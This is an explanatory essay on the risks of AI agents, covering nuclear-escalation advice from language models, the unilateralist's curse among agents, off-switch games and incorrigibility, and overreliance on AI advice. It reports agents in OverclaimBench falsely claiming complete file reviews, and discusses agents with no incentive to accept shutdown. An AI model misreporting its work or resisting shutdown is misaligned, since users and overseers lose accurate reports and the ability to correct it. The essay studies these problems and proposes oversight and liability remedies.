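Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so for now the more immediate risk is bad advice. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports a December test of eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. On questions about escalation, some models recommended a nuclear option about 23% of the time and others about 8%. The models recommended one in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should base policy on war games that use language models unless there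 is a safety case, a documented argument for safety that outsiders can check.

### When any one agent can act alone

When any member of a group can act for everyone, the most optimistic member decides, so the group can make a bad decision even if nobody in it wants a conflict. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose ten agents look after a shared database, and any one of them can apply a proposed change. Half of the proposals are good and gain 10, while the rest lose 10. Each agent judges a proposal correctly 90% of the time, so an agent that judges a proposal good is right to be 90% confident in it.

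A single agent would gain an average of 4 per proposal. With ten agents, at least one will nearly always apply a good change, but at least one will also apply a bad change 65% of the time, and the average gain falls to 1.7. The group does worse than any member would alone, although every member is calibrated.

Requiring agreement helps, but the amount matters. The table gives the average gain per proposal under four rules. In the last column, the agents are such close copies that they all make the same mistakes:

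| Approvals needed | Agents make separate mistakes | Agents make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Two | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Six | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| All ten | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Requiring all ten to approve is as bad here as letting any one of them act, because a single mistaken refusal blocks a good change. A majority gets almost every decision right and also protects the group from a reckless member. If one agent approves everything, the average gain falls to zero when one approval is enough, but stays close to 5 when six are needed.

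Agents can also avoid the curse by reasoning like Alice and Bob. If nine others have studied a proposal and turned it down, an agent that likes it should conclude that its own judgment is almost certainly wrong. Its 90% confidence was calibrated to its own evidence, but is too high given the other nine judgments.

If agents share a model and make identical mistakes, they don't suffer from the curse, because ten of them are no more likely than one to approve a bad change. But a vote among them is useless for the same reason. If their shared training data makes them too optimistic about a certain kind of change, they will all approve it.

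Real copies of a model probably lie between these extremes. When Scale AI asked models the same escalation question five times, they gave five identical answers for only 43% of prompts on average. Ten copies could therefore disagree often enough for one to do something rash, and still share many errors. Models from different companies may also share errors, as three did when Kaddour and colleagues asked them to predict whether their patches would work. A majority rule is therefore safest if some votes come from people or automatic tests.

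### Letting a person stop the agent

Sometimes the agent should ask the person it works for before acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, shows when an agent would want to. The agent can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. It wants what the person wants but isn't sure what that is. Let u be the plan's value to the person, who knows it. Acting is worth the average of u, and switching off is worth zero. If the agent waits, the person approves the plan when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so waiting is worth

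average of max(u, 0)

This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. It is greater than both if the agent thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of gaining the person 10 and a 40% chance of losing her 20, and interrupting her costs 1. The agent's choice depends on how likely it thinks the plan is to be good:

| Believed chance that the plan is good | Expected from acting | Expected from waiting | Choice | True average result |
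|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | −2 | 5 | Wait | 5 |
| 80% | 4 | 7 | Wait | 5 |
| 97% | 9.1 | 8.7 | Act | −2 |

The agent that is 80% confident is overconfident, but it still asks, so its error does no harm. The agent that is 97% confident doesn't ask, because it thinks a mistake is too unlikely to justify the interruption. Calibration would solve the problem in this example.

It wouldn't always do so, because people make mistakes too. Suppose the agent is rightly 90% confident in its plan, and the person decides correctly only 80% of the time. Acting is worth 7, while waiting is worth 6.8 even with no penalty for the interruption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, and their agent defers less as the person becomes less reliable. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game and shows that an agent may also avoid shutdown when it knows something the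 person doesn't, even if the person is perfectly rational.

Ryan Carey raised a different objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. If programmers make a mistake when they specify what the person might want, the agent may rule out what the person actually wants and have no incentive to obey a command to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that this incentive also disappears once an agent has learned all it can from people, even if what it has learned is wrong, because asking them tells it nothing new.

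The argument also assumes that the agent wants to serve the person. An agent that earns a point for every finished task gains nothing by letting the person stop it, even if its beliefs are accurate. For actions that could do serious harm, a developer would do better to require approval through a system the agent can't override than to rely on the agent's uncertainty.

### Reports that hide unfinished work

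A person can stop a bad plan only if she knows what the agent has done. In OverclaimBench, the September 2026 test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, twelve models were asked to review collections of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. This count favors the agents, because a file counted as read if the agent saw a single line that appeared nowhere else. The collections were short enough for each model to handle all the text at once.

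In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the final report misled the user. In 52.8% of incomplete runs, it falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Reports from a company's more capable models were no less likely to mislead users about gaps.

The researchers had planted defects in the files, such as faults in a payments system. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted they hadn't finished missed 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest.

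These rates may not apply to ordinary work. The researchers used only five kinds of review, and made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

A false report of this kind may not come from overconfidence. The agent had a record of which files it had opened, so it didn't have to estimate anything. Calibrated confidence wouldn't be enough to prevent such a report either, because an agent could accurately estimate a 70% chance that a system is free of serious faults and still claim to have read files it never opened.

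When agents were required to share the work with helper agents, they opened more files, but 83% to 100% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model. Training against the problem hasn't removed it either. OpenAI had rewarded an earlier model for admitting failure on impossible tasks, yet the later GPT-5.6 models misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

The evidence favours checking agents' reports independently. A program can compare the files an agent claims to have read with the log of what it opened, and send the report back if they don't match. Developers could use the same comparison in training, so that an agent never gets more reward for falsely claiming to have read a file than for admitting it didn't.

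### People who stop saying "I don't know"

AI systems can also make people overconfident. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

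In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI, but only 3% of the time when they could ask for its advice. Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, when nothing was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI advice to 9.2% with it. Confidence, which only one of these experiments measured, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. The effect was similar when the advice appeared unrequested.

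The fall in accuracy came from the AI's errors. People with advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers that would have been correct. We can't tell whether a confident tone contributed, because Marcoccia and colleagues never compared confident advice with hesitant advice. Answering more often would be sensible if the advice were usually right, but they didn't test such advice, so we don't know whether people would be as quick to stop saying "I don't know" when given it.

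Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In another experiment, some people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. Among those with AI, this raised the share who declined to answer from 2% to 8% and the share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. If the 16% is a share of all questions, they still lost about 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for people without AI, and would have done better to decline every question.

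The most promising remedy here is to train the model with a proper scoring rule or a penalty for wrong answers. If it then declined a question, people would have no wrong answer to copy. If it gave an answer with a low probability, that would help only if people paid attention to the probability, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether they do. For important decisions, people would still need to check the advice against another source.

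### Who pays when the agent fails

Liability for errors could help with several of these problems, because the people who suffer from an agent's mistakes are often not the ones who decide how it behaves. Suppose an operator earns 1 whenever its agent completes a task, and each failure does the user 2 worth of damage. If the operator must pay for the damage, the agent should accept a task only if its chance of success is above two thirds. The table shows what it does when its true chance is 50%:

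| Agent's belief | Operator doesn't pay for failures | Operator pays for failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (accurate) | Accepts | Declines |
| 80% | Accepts | Accepts |

Neither calibration nor liability is enough on its own here. Without liability, even a calibrated agent takes the job, like the earlier coding agent that lost nothing by failing. An overconfident agent takes it by mistake even when liability applies, but the user gets her money back and the operator has a reason to find out how often its agent succeeds.

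Liability also works only if someone can detect the failure and trace it to the agent. A user who believes an agent's false claim that it completed a review may not find the missed defect for months. If a mistake could do more damage than the operator can pay for, liability won't make the operator careful enough, so someone else should have to approve the action first.
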